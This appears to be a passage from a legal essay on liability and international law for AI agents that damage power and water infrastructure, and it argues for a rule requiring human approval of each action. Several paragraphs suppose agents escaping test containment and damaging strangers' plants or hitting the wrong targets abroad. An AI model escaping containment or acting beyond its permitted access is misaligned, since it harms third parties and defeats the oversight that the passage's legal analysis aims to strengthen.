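The two camps are partly talking about different defendants. The taskforce expects that developers of general-purpose models will often not be liable, which is close to Rossini's point. Ordinary negligence law seems adequate in most cases where a utility puts an agent in charge of its own pumps, but much less adequate where an escaped model damages a stranger's plant in a way nobody predicted.

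Liability matters more in the United States because, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Claimants must still prove the rest of their case, including causation.

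A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concedes that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a utility's agent has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of causing $500 million of harm, and an approval gate costing $50,000 a year would prevent it. The average harm is $500,000 a year, so the gate is worth buying. But if the utility could pay only $10 million before going bankrupt, its average liability is $10,000 a year, and it saves money by not buying the gate.

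Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that the fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and argues for regulation before harm occurs. For the same reason, a utility could keep fewer records of its agent's near misses, which is a good reason to make approval logs compulsory.

### When the agent belongs to a state

If an agent that damages a power grid belongs to another country's military, victims and prosecutors can do little, and the dispute is mostly between governments. The first issue is whether the agent's actions can be attributed to the state. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its official bodies do, even when they exceed their orders. So if a government's cyber unit sent an agent to attack one substation and the agent also damaged a second, the government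 could not excuse the additional damage by saying that the agent went beyond its instructions.

Acts by private hackers are harder to attribute to a state. They count as the state's if the hackers follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. Merely encouraging a group to make trouble for a neighbouring country's energy companies may not be enough. This difficulty comes from the relationship between the government and the group, so it would be the same if the group used no AI.

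Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, assumes that attribution has succeeded and argues that autonomous software is a tool, so its effects matter more than the method. Stuxnet reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, and lawyers generally consider that serious enough to be a use of force. Haataja imagines an AI version that receives only a goal and works out the steps itself. If it caused comparable damage in the wrong country by mistake, the state that launched it would still have broken the law, because the ban on force does not depend on intention.

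According to Haataja, an action can violate a state's sovereignty without intent, although states disagree about what counts as a violation. France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems does, New Zealand does not count every intrusion, and the UK does not recognise a separate rule on sovereignty. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs, however, requires an intention to coerce.

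A voluntary UN norm from 2015 also depends on intention. Under it, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services to the public. A state whose AI agent accidentally damaged a foreign waterworks might breach that country's sovereignty without violating the norm.

### Approval in armed conflict

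The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The main treaty on the subject also gives special protection to drinking-water installations, dams and nuclear power stations. These rules do not require a person to approve each command. But if an agent works for days with nobody watching, it is hard to see who could cancel the attack when a supposedly military substation turns out to supply a hospital.

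Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, find a gap in how the law treats civilians who use AI agents to carry out attacks. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian hacker who approves each step of an agent's attack takes a direct part. One who gives the agent a goal and leaves it to run seems not to, because the harm comes many steps later, from the agent's decisions. The usual tests would put this hacker in the same category as someone who designs or manufactures weapons.

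Saito and colleagues reject a comparison with self-copying programs like Morris's, which might suggest that the later steps don't matter. They reason that a worm follows rules its author wrote before releasing it, while an agent chooses its methods after release, using information it has gathered itself. They regard the result as contrary to the law's purpose, because the second hacker wanted the harm just as much as the first.

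Their conclusion is consistent with Haataja's, because he asks whether a state is responsible for the effects of its software, while they ask whether an individual civilian may be attacked. The hacker who walked away could still be guilty of a crime. But in this part of the law, approving each action increases the approver's legal danger, which gives a hacker another reason not to approve them.

### Automatic counter-attacks

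Some defensive systems could go beyond blocking an intruder and disrupt the computer the attack seems to come from. Haataja describes a fictional system called Chaos that does this across borders for a government. If the disruption amounts to force, it is lawful only in self-defence. Chaos would have to determine that a particular state was responsible, that the intrusion was grave enough to be an armed attack, that force was necessary and that its response was proportionate. Force would not be necessary if blocking the traffic were enough. Some of these judgements depend on politics and strategy, so engineers cannot fully program them in advance.

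Attackers also often work through other people's machines. Chaos might trace an attack on a power grid to a server at a hospital in a third country and shut that server down. Haataja considers such automatic responses legally riskier than planned attacks, whose target and likely effects people know beforehand.

A private utility that tried this would intend its agent to enter somebody else's computer, an intention that was missing in the escaped tests. If the agent then crashed the hospital's server, clause (B) of the CFAA would fit well, and the case would resemble Morris.

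Governments may authorise some private counter-attacks. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a US presidential memorandum of August 2026 that sets up a programme for companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. The memorandum excludes operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to count as a use of force, but it does not exclude AI agents. Because the government would control the operations, the United States would probably be responsible if an agent hit the wrong target. The article recommends testing, certification by senior officials, live monitoring and a way to shut the agents down.

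Requiring a person to approve each action makes sense here because defenders can block the incoming traffic immediately, which gives people time to decide whether to disrupt a computer abroad.

### What a per-action rule would add

A rule requiring human approval of each action would make the most difference when a utility runs its own agent. Hacking laws do not cover that agent because the utility has given it permission, and negligence normally requires harm. Under the rule, acting without approval would itself be a violation. A regulator could penalise a utility whose agent opened the wrong breaker without approval, even if another line carried the load and no customer noticed.

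A law requiring human approval would also help victims. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm, so claimants would no longer have to argue about what a careful utility would have done. In England, they could rely on the breach only if Parliament intended to let them sue. A legislature could go further and require a utility that skipped an approval to prove that a competent approver would have agreed to the command.

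The law should say that an approval is not a defence by itself. Otherwise utilities would pay people to click "approve" without reviewing the action, and courts might accept those clicks as proof of care. The duty of care should fall on the utility, which chooses the screens and staffing. Individual operators should face penalties only if they knowingly or recklessly approve a harmful action.

For attackers, who already face long sentences, the rule would add almost nothing.

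The largest gap a new rule could fill is the case where an agent escapes a test, but the rule would have to apply to developers too. A legislature could make a developer liable whenever an agent under its control sends a listed command to someone else's infrastructure without valid approval, whether or not anyone intended the access. Fines and compensation would be more suitable than prison, since the developer may have tried hard to contain the agent. The law could also reduce the fine for developers that report an escape promptly, so that they have less reason to avoid looking for one.
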